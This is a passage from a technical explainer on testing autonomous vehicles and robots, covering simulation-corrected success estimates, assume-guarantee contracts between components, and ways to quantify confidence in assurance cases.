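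Simulation helped the same researchers very little when they measured how accurately a four-legged robot followed speed commands, because the correlation between simulated and real errors over 200 pairs was only 0.07. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a model that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. By their formula, 145 pairs could then replace 200 live trials, but including the 50 training pairs brings the total to 195. The variance they measured, using all 200 pairs, fell by about 6%.

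In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) evaluated a robot arm that picks up and puts down objects. They tested two control programs on 60 real objects at a time, simulated the same objects, and added hundreds of simulated objects from another library.

| Test | Correlation | Live trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Car at intersections | 0.995 | 83% |
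| Four-legged robot, before training the model | 0.07 | None |
| Arm, first program | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Arm, second program, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| Arm, second program, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

The last two rows show that a correlation depends on the test cases as well as the simulator. One of the four starting positions was hard for both the real and the simulated arm. Without that position, the simulation could not predict the smaller differences that remained. A high correlation across easy and hard conditions together may therefore not hold within either group.

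The arm's savings are also smaller than the 1 − ρ² formula suggests, because Badithela and colleagues used a weight of 1 and a stricter interval that is valid for any number of trials. In a separate test, they treated one simulator as reality and found that ordinary control-variate intervals could become less reliable with more simulated runs. Their extra simulated objects also matched the real ones only approximately, so the experiment did not fully meet the condition that both sets come from the same distribution.

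*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compares corrected estimates with results from a much larger live sample. One control program for a robot arm grasped a letter-shaped object in 65% of 300 real trials. Three sets of 20 real trials gave estimates of 75%, 55% and 75%, which became 70%, 66% and 71% after correction with 1,000 simulated trials. For a second program, with a success rate of 60%, the correction changed estimates of 65%, 65% and 55% to 57%, 57% and 62%. The corrected estimates were more consistent for both programs, but three sets are too few to measure the improvement well. For the first program, the standard deviation fell from 11.5 points to 2.6. A reduction that large would normally require a correlation of about 0.97 between simulated and real results, so it was probably due in part to chance.

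### When testers cannot pair the runs

Pairing requires testers to reproduce the live conditions in simulation, but they can't always measure those conditions well enough. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *X4Val* with a robot arm that stacks cubes, because they had no equipment to record the cubes' exact positions. They trained a model on 5,000 simulated attempts and then on real ones to predict success from a photograph of the starting position. They then used the model's predictions in place of the simulated results. They could add more predictions by arranging and photographing the cubes, without running the robot.

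They also used this method to reuse results from five earlier versions of a driving program, with closed-loop simulation standing in for real driving. The variance of the estimate for the current version fell by 38%, so 200 results gave about the same precision as 325 would have without the old data. Unlike Bayesian pooling, this method doesn't require testers to decide how much to discount old results. The old results only train the model, so unrepresentative ones make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

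In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, Chen and Weng (2026) use simulations to place imaginary bets. For each possible success rate, a gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the live results will differ from that rate. A group of simulators determines the bets, and those that predict the live results well gain influence. If the rate is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so testers rule out every rate for which the gambler reaches that amount. The remaining rates form an interval. Poor simulators make it wider, but it remains valid even if testers check it after every trial.

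In the experiments, the intervals were on average about half as wide as those from the comparison methods, and about two-thirds as wide with 30 or fewer live trials. Some of the "simulators" were generic probability distributions with no model of the robot, so these figures do not show how much a realistic simulation helps.

### When live and simulated results disagree

Testers first need to know whether a disagreement is larger than chance would produce. In the example's 40 pairs, the simulation did better in 3 and the vehicle did better in 1. Even if neither had an advantage, four disagreements would split at least that unevenly 63% of the time, so the 5-point gap alone is not a reason to change the simulation.

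Even a perfect simulation will sometimes disagree with a live run, because the vehicle's results can vary between runs of the same case. If the vehicle succeeds 80% of the time in both simulated and live runs, a simulated run and a live run will disagree 32% of the time. Repeating a few live runs shows how large this effect is. Badithela and colleagues reduced it by averaging the simulated results from 20 slightly different starting positions and by giving the real and simulated control programs the same random seed.

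When the gap between simulated and live results is larger, testers should check the live test as well as the simulation, since someone may have misplaced an obstacle or loaded old software. They can then replay the recorded conditions in simulation and change one factor at a time. For robot arms, common causes of disagreement include lighting, surface textures and friction. Until the testers find the cause, they should rely on the live results in the affected conditions. They shouldn't average the two results, because if the vehicle succeeds in 60% of live runs and 90% of simulated ones, the 75% average isn't its success rate in either setting.

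A repair can make the simulation match the live results for the wrong reason. In the earlier test cycle, the simulation predicted 28 finds in 40 runs, the vehicle made 17, and the testers blamed silt. They could have raised the simulated silt noise until the simulation also predicted 17 finds, whatever the real cause was. If the cause was vibration from the thrusters at full speed, the repaired simulation would predict too few finds on slow passes through silty water and too many on fast passes through clear water. The testers can avoid this by measuring sonar noise in silty water with the thrusters off.

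Repairing the simulation also undermines the paired correction if testers use the same live runs for both. Suppose they adjust the simulation until it matches all 40 live results. The correction falls to zero, the correlation appears perfect, and the margin of error shrinks to less than one point. The estimate then comes entirely from the simulation, and testers have not checked it against any independent live results.

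Testers can prevent this by repairing the simulation with some live runs and calculating the correction from others. Luo, Watson and colleagues do the same with their prediction model. To avoid wasting data, they divide the live results into groups, train the model on all but one group, calculate the correction from the group left out, and repeat this for each group. This works when a computer does the fitting, but an engineer who repairs a simulation by hand can't forget the runs they have already seen, so the team needs new live runs after each repair.

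The guidebook also recommends independent, government-owned simulations, which give the developer less opportunity to adjust the simulation in the product's favour.

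## Inferring mission success from tests of the parts

Testers usually have many more results for separate tasks than for complete missions. Suppose the survey vehicle succeeds in 95% of trials at each of its four tasks, which are reaching the area, searching it, classifying objects and returning. If a mission needs all four and their failures are independent, the chance of success is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81

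If a mission requires ten tasks that each have a 95% chance of success, and their failures are independent, the mission has about a 60% chance of success. But the failures are rarely independent, because every task in a mission takes place in the same water, with the same battery and software.

### Shared conditions

Suppose the water is clear in 80% of missions and murky in 20%. Each task succeeds 99% of the time in clear water and 79% in murky water, so its average is still 95%. Suppose the vehicle also carries two obstacle sensors with the same success rates, and needs only one of them to work. If failures are independent within each kind of water, these are the results:

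| | Clear water | Murky water | All missions | Calculated from the 95% average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four tasks succeed | 96% | 39% | 85% | 81% |
| Both sensors fail | 0.01% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 0.25% |

Failures cluster in the murky missions. This clustering raises the overall rate of mission success, because a second failed task does no further harm to a mission that has already failed. But it also makes the pair of sensors less useful, because the backup tends to fail when the main sensor does.

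For two sensors with the same failure rate q in each condition, the chance that both fail is

(mean of q)² + variance of q = 0.0025 + 0.0064 = 0.0089

Multiplying the average failure rates leaves out the variance, which makes up most of the joint failure rate here. If one of the sensors failed 5% of the time in any water, both would fail in only 0.25% of missions, even if the other still performed poorly in murky water. A backup is therefore most useful when its weaknesses differ from those of the part it backs up. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that redundant parts may also share software, calibration, communication links or power.

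Testers can put limits on the chance of mission success even if they know nothing about how failures coincide. With four tasks that each succeed 95% of the time, mission success is 80% if the tasks never fail together and 95% if they always do. Multiplying the four success rates gives 81%, which is close to the worst case. The chance that both sensors fail could be anything from 0 to 5%, so testers shouldn't claim the multiplied figure of 0.25% without evidence about joint failures.

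The averages also don't show that most missions in murky water fail. If half the missions in the next deployment are in murky water, the success rate drops to 68%. Testers therefore need to report each task's results by condition, multiply the rates within each condition, and weight the products by the operating profile. This method accounts only for recorded conditions. If "murky" covers everything from slight haze to zero visibility, failures will still cluster where visibility is worst.

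### How one task affects the next

Tasks in a sequence also depend on each other directly. The exact rule for the mission uses conditional probabilities, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

P(mission) = P(reach) × P(search | reach) × P(classify | reach and search) × P(return | all three)

The survey vehicle has 100 spare minutes, enough to look again at 20 doubtful objects. If a current delays it by an hour on the way out, it has time for only eight. Classification tests that always start with the full 100 minutes would overstate its performance. Testers can avoid this by recording the charge, position error and any damage at the end of each task, and starting the next task's tests from those conditions.

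### Errors that pass between functions

Late position data, as in the earlier planner example, is only one of the perception errors that can make a planner hit an obstacle. To test the planner with realistic errors of every kind, testers can measure them and feed them to it:

1. They run the perception software on sonar recordings of objects whose true positions they know.
2. They log every miss, false alarm, position error and delay, along with the conditions.
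3. They simulate the planner with errors drawn from that log, or from a statistical model fitted to it.

Such a model replaces both the sensors and the perception software, so testers don't need to simulate the sensors in detail (*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, 2025).

The model has to reproduce how errors are correlated as well as how often they occur. Suppose the vehicle takes five sonar images of a rock as it approaches, and the software misses the rock in 10% of images. If the misses are independent, the software misses the rock in all five images in only one of every 100,000 approaches. But if the misses occur only because the rock is invisible from certain directions, and 10% of approaches come from those directions, the software misses it in all five images in one of every ten approaches, even though the miss rate per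 image is still 10%.

In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026), researchers ran the same driverless-car planner three times from each of 1,440 moments in recorded drives. The planner received the reference positions of other road users in the first run, the positions a low-compute detector would have reported in the second, and those from a more thorough detector in the third. The difference between the runs therefore comes from perception alone. Recordings are less useful over longer periods, because the planner's choices change what the sensors would detect next. Testing over those periods requires a simulation in which the perception errors respond to the vehicle's movements.

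A single accuracy score for perception or prediction doesn't show how well the planner will do. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) compares 48 prediction models whose errors the researchers controlled. The best and worst models for planning had the same total error, and the difference depended on whether the errors affected features that mattered to the task.

Testers can also score both functions on the same runs to see which one needs work. *StopWatch* (2026) found that three kinds of perception error accounted for 69% of failures in a system that navigates to named objects: reporting an object that was not in view, judging it to be closer than it was, and missing it in plain sight. *VLAN* (2026) found that one vision-language model identified the obstacle correctly but still chose an unsuccessful action in 23.3% of runs, so better perception alone would not have fixed those runs.

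In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) calculate the probability that a whole system succeeds, in this case that a car meets its safety requirement near a pedestrian. They combine the car's control rules with a confusion matrix, which gives the rate at which a classifier assigns each label to each kind of object. Because a confusion matrix contains only averages, it doesn't show whether a pedestrian missed in one image is likely to be missed again in the next.

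### Contracts between parts

An assume-guarantee contract states what a part must deliver and the conditions under which it must deliver it. For example, the survey vehicle's perception software might guarantee that every reported position is within one metre of the true position and at most half a second old, provided the vehicle turns no faster than 10 degrees a second. If the vehicle travels at two metres a second, the delay adds at most one more metre of error. A planner that leaves three metres around every obstacle therefore has at least one metre to spare.

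Testers can check each part against its contract, then prove that the guarantees together satisfy the mission requirement. They also have to check that each part's behaviour meets the assumptions in the other parts' contracts. For example, a perception guarantee that assumes slower turns no longer applies if the planner turns at 20 degrees a second to avoid a rock, even though both parts may have passed their own tests.

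In *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) measured the difference between two requirements for a simulated warehouse robot's controller, which sets the robot's speed and turning rate. The robot had to cross a worker's path, stay at least 0.4 metres from the worker and stop at a dock. Everything except the controller was fixed. The first requirement described only the mission and assumed that the other parts were perfect. The researchers derived the second from the other parts' contracts, including the turning limits on which those parts depend.

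Damera and colleagues then applied both requirements to 384 controller designs. Unit tests based on the mission requirement accepted 112 designs, of which 88 were unsafe when the other parts performed at the limits of their contracts. The contract-based requirement accepted 12, all safe. They also proved that some unsafe controllers behave exactly like safe ones when the other parts work perfectly, so no number of unit tests with perfect stand-ins for those parts can distinguish them.

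The contract-based requirement was also strict. It must have rejected at least 12 safe designs, since the less strict mission requirement had accepted 24. In a variant with slower perception and a smaller menu, the contract-based requirement rejected every design.

Contracts are harder to write for machine learning because nobody can specify in advance how accurate the software will be. The method in *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead samples the perception software's errors across positions and conditions and fits a bound that contains almost all of them. It then checks whether the controller is safe for every error within the bound. If it isn't, the method narrows the range of conditions or finds a case that violates the safety requirement. For an aircraft that lands by camera, the method identified a low sun as a possible cause of unsafe landings.

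A weakness of that guarantee is that some errors can exceed the bound. With their formula, testers need about 15,000 samples to be 95% confident that the true share of errors within the bound is at most one percentage point below the measured share. Even if 99% of position estimates are within the bound and errors are independent, only 37% of landings that use 100 images will have every estimate within it. The other landings may still be safe, but the proof doesn't cover them.

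A controller can also use the measured error bound during operation. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) landed a small drone safely with a controller that used the bound, while a controller without it failed.

### Saving tests with contracts

Contracts can also reduce the number of tests needed. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an automatic braking system that takes the median of three distance readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees a reading within a given error bound if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees the same if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, at least two of the three readings are within the bound, so the median must be too. The testers can prove this and use their simulations for other conditions.

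Suppose both of the manufacturers' guarantees apply in 90% of driving. If a thousand tests spread over all conditions produce no failures, they rule out failure rates above about 0.3%. If all thousand are instead run in the remaining 10% of conditions, again without a failure, they rule out rates above about 0.3% there, which limits failures to about 0.03% of all driving. This limit is ten times lower, but it relies on the guarantees being true. In simplified braking and drone examples, Vin and colleagues obtained stronger guarantees with this approach than with whole-system testing, using the same amount of computing.

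*Towards Better Test Coverage* (Graebener, Badithela and Murray, 2022) uses contracts to combine tests instead of parts. In one test, a car changes lanes in front of another car, and in a second, it changes lanes behind one. The combined test makes it pull in between two cars, which checks both abilities in one run. If passing one test automatically means passing the other, the combined run has to check each ability separately at some point so that the testers can tell which one they have checked.

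Some tests cannot be combined. *Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Compositional Testing*, a later thesis chapter from the California Institute of Technology, gives the example of a car that must brake from its top speed but has to drive more slowly in poor visibility, so no single run can test top-speed braking and poor visibility together. The chapter also describes how to split a failed test. If two aircraft fail to swap positions in formation, testers can derive simpler manoeuvres to find out which aircraft was responsible. These demonstrations use small grid worlds, and the chapter calls the ideas preliminary.

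### Emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour comes from the interaction of parts and doesn't occur in any of them alone. It may be intended, as when several vehicles split up a search. Porter and colleagues warn against using the term for all unexpected behaviour. A car that takes a shortcut through a cornfield because its software can't recognise invalid driving surfaces has an ordinary fault, which testers could have predicted from the car alone.

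They recommend degrading or removing whole modules in simulation to find out how much a system depends on interactions between its own modules. Interactions between separate systems are harder to test. Suppose two survey vehicles both follow the rule "wait until the other vehicle has passed". Each works well among ferries and fishing boats, but if they meet, both wait until their batteries run low. This can happen even if the vehicles don't communicate, because each one changes the other's surroundings.

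Porter and colleagues predict that testing systems in pairs will not be enough, because a change in one system's behaviour can spread through a second to a third. Ten systems form 45 pairs but 1,013 groups of two or more. They suggest choosing groups by how likely, critical and inflexible their interactions are, running cheap simulations of those groups, and checking the simulations in a regular joint exercise.

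People often compensate for poor coordination between machines, but their interactions with machines can also cause accidents. Porter and colleagues trace the collisions of US Navy destroyers in the Pacific, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the false missile alert in Hawaii to poor interaction between people and systems. Tests of the machines without their operators could not have examined those interactions.

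The *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* calls integration testing necessary but not sufficient, because some effects may appear only in complex real environments. For example, one unsafe controller for the warehouse robot passed its unit tests and then kept the worker safe in all 30 ordinary runs of the complete simulated robot. The researchers then searched for a difficult situation in which every other part still met its contract. In that situation, the robot came too close to the worker in 6 of 22 runs, once within 0.14 metres.

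The researchers also tried a controller that turned too fast for the robot's position-finding software to stay accurate. It passed every unit test that assumed the neighbouring components worked perfectly. With this controller installed, the complete robot stopped 26 centimetres from the dock in all nine runs, outside the 10-centimetre tolerance, but reported success each time. The controller had failed the contract-based requirement before integration. The first version of the researchers' own reference controller had also failed that requirement because it turned too fast.

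### How far composition can replace tests of the whole

Supporters of composition point out that any change to a system makes earlier test results for the whole system uncertain. With contracts, testers may need to recheck only the part that changed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes this argument for learned components, provided that the new part meets the same contract and the assumptions behind any probabilities still hold.

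Porter and colleagues are less optimistic, warning that a new module can disrupt existing functions. They see no clear way to repeat the old tests thoroughly, cheaply and quickly after each change. The guidebook recommends testing isolated components first, but calls for comprehensive system-level tests when a component is a black box.

The disagreement is largely about whether engineers can list every way the parts affect each other. If they can, the proof applies to the real machine. But if thruster vibration disturbs the survey vehicle's sonar and no contract mentions vibration, the proof applies only to a vehicle without vibration. Damera and colleagues had to change four contract limits and repair the perception software after calibration runs of the complete robot. They still accept a controller only after testing it on that robot. Their results support using contracts to find unsafe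 designs early, but they do not support skipping the final tests.

Many developers also lack the component tests that composition requires. *Fine-grained Testing for Autonomous Driving Software* (2025) found that most packages in Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system, had no official unit tests.

Testers can check a success rate calculated from the parts against the results of complete missions. Suppose the task results predict 85% success, but the survey vehicle completes only 28 of 40 missions. If the prediction were right, a result that poor would occur about 1% of the time, so the testers should look for an interaction they have missed. A good match is weaker evidence, because if the true rate were 75%, a 40-mission test would detect the shortfall at the usual 5% significance level less than half the time.

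This check is much less useful for rare failures. Suppose the failure rate calculated from the parts is one in 10,000 missions, but an unlisted interaction causes one more failure in every 1,000. The real failure rate is then eleven times the calculated one, yet forty ordinary missions have a 96% chance of showing no failure. Testers are more likely to find such an interaction if they choose missions that push several parts to the limits of their contracts at once, as in the warehouse experiment.

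## Combining different kinds of evidence in an assurance case

Before the survey vehicle enters service, its testers might have a proof about its planner, 10,000 simulated surveys, 40 field trials and a hazard analysis. They can't combine these by averaging, because each kind of evidence describes something different. The proof shows that the planner avoids obstacles if it receives accurate positions. The simulations and trials give success rates under different conditions, and the hazard analysis lists possible accidents without their probabilities. If the testers scored the proof at 100%, the simulations at 90% and the trials at 80%, the average would be 90%, but that figure would not be the probability of any event.

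An assurance case combines evidence by linking each item to the claim it supports. It starts with a top claim about the system and divides it into subclaims until evidence can support each one. Each division includes an argument for why the subclaims are enough to establish the claim above them. The case also includes defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or an argument, and the answers to them.

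The approach comes from British safety regulation. In the 1970s, a government committee found that detailed rules encouraged companies to comply without thinking and were often out of date. Britain then began requiring operators to assess their own risks and choose suitable precautions, as Graydon and Holloway (2016) recount in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*.

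### A case for one task

Suppose the top claim is that the survey vehicle, moving over the seabed at two metres a second, will not hit a fixed obstacle during its search pattern, in any amount of silt. The testers might support it like this:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Defeater | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner stays three metres from the reported position of every obstacle | Proof | The onboard code may differ from the model in the proof | The code kept that distance in 10,000 simulated surveys |
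| Reported positions are within one metre of the truth and at most half a second old | Sonar recordings of objects at known positions | No recordings come from heavy silt | None yet |
| The vehicle stays within half a metre of its planned course | 40 field trials | All the trials began with a full battery | Ten trials with a low battery gave the same result |
| Nothing else can steer the vehicle into an obstacle | Hazard analysis | An emergency ascent bypasses the planner | Engineers added an obstacle check to the ascent |

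As in the earlier contract between perception and planning, position error and delay can each take a metre of the planner's margin. Drift from the course can take another half metre, leaving half a metre between the vehicle and the obstacle.

The missing silt recordings are an undercutting defeater, which gives a reason to doubt a claim. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a rebutting defeater gives a reason to believe the claim is false. Suppose the testers make 20 recordings in heavy silt, and in six of them the software misplaces an object by up to 2.5 metres. Those six recordings would be a rebutting defeater, because the errors could total four metres and the margin is only three.

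The testers narrow the top claim to light silt, which their original recordings cover, because more successful simulations with accurate positions would not repair the argument. They could instead widen the margin to five metres, but the vehicle would search less of the seabed around each wreck, and engineers would have to redo the proof. The narrower claim needs a new subclaim that the vehicle will leave the area if the silt thickens. An onboard monitor might supply some of the evidence for this subclaim.

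### Notations and methods

The example follows the claims-arguments-evidence structure, which the *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* recommends. The guidebook advises developers to build the case alongside the system, so that they can still change the design if an argument turns out to be weak. It warns that large cases take a lot of time and money to maintain, and that overall confidence is hard to calculate.

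*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) as the most widely used way to draw an assurance case. In GSN, claims are rectangles called goals, arguments are parallelograms called strategies, and items of evidence are circles called solutions. Other symbols mark context and assumptions, and a hollow diamond marks a goal or strategy that still needs work. An extension adds defeaters.

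A drawing of the argument helps because the documents can be very long. Yu and colleagues cite an air traffic control case that could exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the argument in that much material may check only how it is presented. The review method in the GSN standard therefore has four stages: understand the argument, check the notation, check that the argument is fully expressed, and try to defeat it.

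Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), of the University of York, developed a method for assuring machine-learning components in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The method's six stages cover the component's role in the wider system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Developers gather evidence at each stage and fit it into ready-made argument patterns. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and reports that the full process produces 34 items of evidence.

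With AMLAS, a reviewer could trace a claim about missed mines back to the sonar recordings used for training. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS covers only offline supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples before release. It would not cover a classifier that continued to learn at sea.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter approach in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), after seeing existing assurance cases struggle with autonomous systems driven by machine learning. Assessors first check that each claim must be true if its subclaims are true and certain stated conditions hold. They then look for defeaters, and may build a counter-case for the opposite claim. They consider numerical confidence only after these steps.

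The goal of an assurance case is an argument that no credible new information would overturn. This is hard to achieve for a machine that will encounter conditions nobody has listed. Assessors may leave some doubts unresolved, but they have to show that the risk is negligible or that they can manage the total risk. For example, ten minor warnings from a program that checks software might be acceptable, but a hundred would not be.

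Assessors also ask how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. They can compare the probability of the evidence E if the claim C is true with its probability if C is false:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

If a safe vehicle passes a test 90% of the time and an unsafe one passes 80% of the time, a pass is weak evidence of safety because it is only about 1.1 times as likely for the safe vehicle. If the unsafe vehicle passes 10% of the time, a pass is 9 times as likely for the safe vehicle.

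### Putting a number on confidence

Suppose the top claim needs five subclaims to be true, and the assessors are 95% confident in each. If the subclaims are independent, confidence in all five is 0.95^5, or 77%, as with the tasks in a mission. If the assessors don't know how the subclaims are related, they can add the 5% doubt in each, which gives confidence of at least 75% in all five.

Confidence in a large argument comes out low whether assessors multiply their confidence in the subclaims or subtract the total of their doubts from 100%. With twenty subclaims at 95% confidence each, the product is 36%, and the doubts add up to 100%, leaving no guaranteed confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tried Assurance 2.0 on a claim that a company would withdraw a dangerous AI function within a week. The assessors were 48% confident that the company would detect a new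 kind of cyberattack in time, 81% confident that it would then update its safety case, and 56% confident that it would take the system offline. The product is 22%, and the doubts add up to more than 100%. The method doesn't specify how much confidence is enough, so assessors have to set their own threshold.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) stopped recommending these two calculations for general use in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. They now choose a formula according to how the subclaims are related. Their example has three subclaims, held at 90%, 85% and 80%:

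| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and their relation is unknown | 100% minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Product | 61% |
| Each depends on those before it | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95, using conditional probabilities | 76% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the concerns | Average | 85% |
| One covers everything that the others cover | Highest value | 90% |
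| Each independently addresses the same concerns | 100% minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The choice of formula affects the result far more than a small change in any of the inputs does. The 85% average is the weighted share of concerns that the evidence has removed. It is particularly easy to misread as confidence in the whole claim. If all three subclaims have to be true, that confidence cannot exceed 80%, the confidence in the weakest subclaim.

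### When agreement adds confidence

Two sources of evidence add the most confidence when they are likely to fail for different reasons. A proof might use the wrong model of the vehicle, while field trials might miss a rare condition. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, gives 90%. If the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%.

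The researchers then multiply the resulting 99.5% by their confidence that the sources really are diverse and independent. If that confidence is 90%, the result is just under 90%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. This result is too low if only the independence is in doubt, because the assessors would still have the test results. Using 95% for the case where the sources aren't independent gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

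Bayesian networks can represent a shared flaw directly. Each node is an uncertain fact, with arrows to the facts that depend on it. Assessors supply the probabilities, and software uses Bayes' theorem to update them when evidence arrives.

Suppose assessors are 80% confident that the survey vehicle is safe before they test it. A safe vehicle passes every test, and an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. The same tracking system scores all the tests, and there is a 10% chance that it has a fault that hides every collision. The chance that an unsafe vehicle appears to pass two tests is

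0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 = 0.136

After two passes, confidence that the vehicle is safe is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.136) = 96.7%

If the tests used separate trackers with independent faults, confidence would be 98.1%. After ten passes, separate trackers would give more than 99.99%, but the shared tracker would give 97.6%, and further tests would barely raise it. Showing that the shared tracker works would raise confidence to 99% after two passes.

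Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such networks where subclaims depend on each other in complex ways. A person has to construct the networks because an assurance case doesn't normally record those dependencies. The probabilities are also hard to justify, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe those in their own worked example as "plucked from the air".

### Dempster-Shafer methods

Dempster-Shafer theory represents ignorance separately from disbelief. After the field trials, an assessor might assign 70% of the weight to "safe" and 10% to "unsafe", and leave 20% undecided. The belief that the vehicle is safe is then 70%, and the plausibility that it is safe is 90%, because only 10% of the weight counts against safety.

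Suppose the simulations give 60% to "safe", 20% to "unsafe" and 20% to undecided, and the other source gives 70%, 10% and 20%. Dempster's rule multiplies the sources' weights and discards the combinations in which one source supports "safe" and the other "unsafe", which make up 20% of the total here. It then rescales the rest to 85% safe, 10% unsafe and 5% undecided.

The rule assumes that the sources are independent, and discarding the conflict between them can produce absurd results. Suppose one analyst gives 99% to an echo being a mine, another gives 99% to it being a net, and each gives the remaining 1% to a rock. The rule then assigns 100% to a rock. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider the whole approach unsuitable for their method because it mixes whether an argument is sound with how strong it is.

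### Counterexamples and replies

Graydon and Holloway, of NASA, examined twelve published schemes for calculating confidence in assurance arguments, and published a journal version of their critique in 2017. Five schemes used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. They altered the schemes' own examples to see whether the results remained plausible, and found counterexamples to nine.

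In one Dempster-Shafer example, engineers argued that a system was safe because they had dealt with 21 hazards. When the evidence about one hazard dropped from 80% sufficient to 5%, support for the safety claim fell only from 80.1% to 76.5%, which was still high enough to accept the argument under the scheme. The researchers then merged 19 of the other hazards into one without changing the system. Support fell to 7.9%, which was low enough to reject the argument.

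In one Bayesian scheme, confidence that the system was safe barely depended on confidence that the list of hazards was complete. Confidence in the system's safety was 89.5% with 85% confidence in the list, and fell only to 86.4% when confidence in the list was cut to 0.1%. Another scheme based its score on whether the engineers who wrote and checked a hazard log were independent and whether information about their competence existed. Two engineers with a long record of incompetence could get a high score, because the record counts as information.

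Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they would have rejected the argument about 21 hazards before calculating anything, because assessors must first accept every subclaim as true. To account for the incomplete list, they multiply confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence in the list. If the first is 90%, the result is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and 0.09% when it is 0.1%. They call the sensitivity to merging or splitting subclaims contrived, because splitting a test campaign into smaller pieces should also reduce confidence in each piece.

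The reply deals with the extreme cases, but it relies on assessors to notice a bad subclaim. Suppose they accept twenty necessary subclaims, with 99% confidence in nineteen and 70% in the last. The averaging formula gives almost 98%, but the chance that all twenty are true cannot exceed 70%. Assessors would need to check the individual figures as well as the average.

Graydon and Holloway also asked for evidence that different assessors reach similar figures, that different but acceptable arguments about one system receive similar scores, and that low scores predict accidents. The last claim is hard to test because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety arguments confidential. Worked examples alone, including those in the reply, cannot supply this evidence.

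### Whether assurance cases find faults

People who argue that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is, which is a form of confirmation bias. Engineers had prepared a safety case for Britain's fleet of Nimrod surveillance aircraft before one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the danger, and that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

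Searching for defeaters is meant to counter this bias, but there is little experimental evidence that it does. In one scheme that Graydon and Holloway reviewed, assessors score both how sufficient and how insufficient the evidence is. Its developers reported from preliminary experience that this reduced confirmation bias, but they did not test it in a controlled experiment.

The review describes one experiment on a numerical confidence scheme, in which 31 master's students judged short arguments and later judged some of them again. Their second answers typically differed from their first by 0.6 to 1.0 categories on the experiment's scale. The scheme's results differed from the students' answers by about as much, but the experimenters had used the same answers to calibrate the scheme. In a survey about another scheme, 21 safety experts watched a presentation about it, and 13 agreed that it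 would make assessments more accurate. Their agreement is weak evidence that the scheme works. Neither study measured whether writing an assurance case helps engineers find faults.

### Updating a case automatically

Developers can link claims to incoming test data, so that new failures lower confidence without waiting for the next review. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* with software that detects traffic cones for a driverless car. Subjective logic, a relative of Dempster-Shafer theory, divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. For r successes and s failures, these are

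belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

In design tests, the software detected 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives 95.6% belief and almost no uncertainty. The researchers added some uncertainty because the test data might not represent real roads. They then ran the software in simulated drives and counted a violation whenever it missed at least half the nearby cones in a camera frame. Three violations in ten frames give 58% belief, 25% disbelief and 17% uncertainty.

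Simply adding those ten results to the original counts would lower the estimated success rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. The researchers' method therefore also shifts belief to disbelief as soon as violations occur, then lets belief recover slowly. This makes the case respond quickly to danger, but the resulting figure is no longer an ordinary estimate of the probability that the claim is true.

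The choice of threshold can also make the results misleading. Software that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, so the method would increase confidence in the software's performance even though the software did far worse than in the design tests. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds may need extensive tuning. Their method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, which is unlikely when a car drives past the same cones. The simulator supplied the true cone positions, which would be harder to obtain on a real road.

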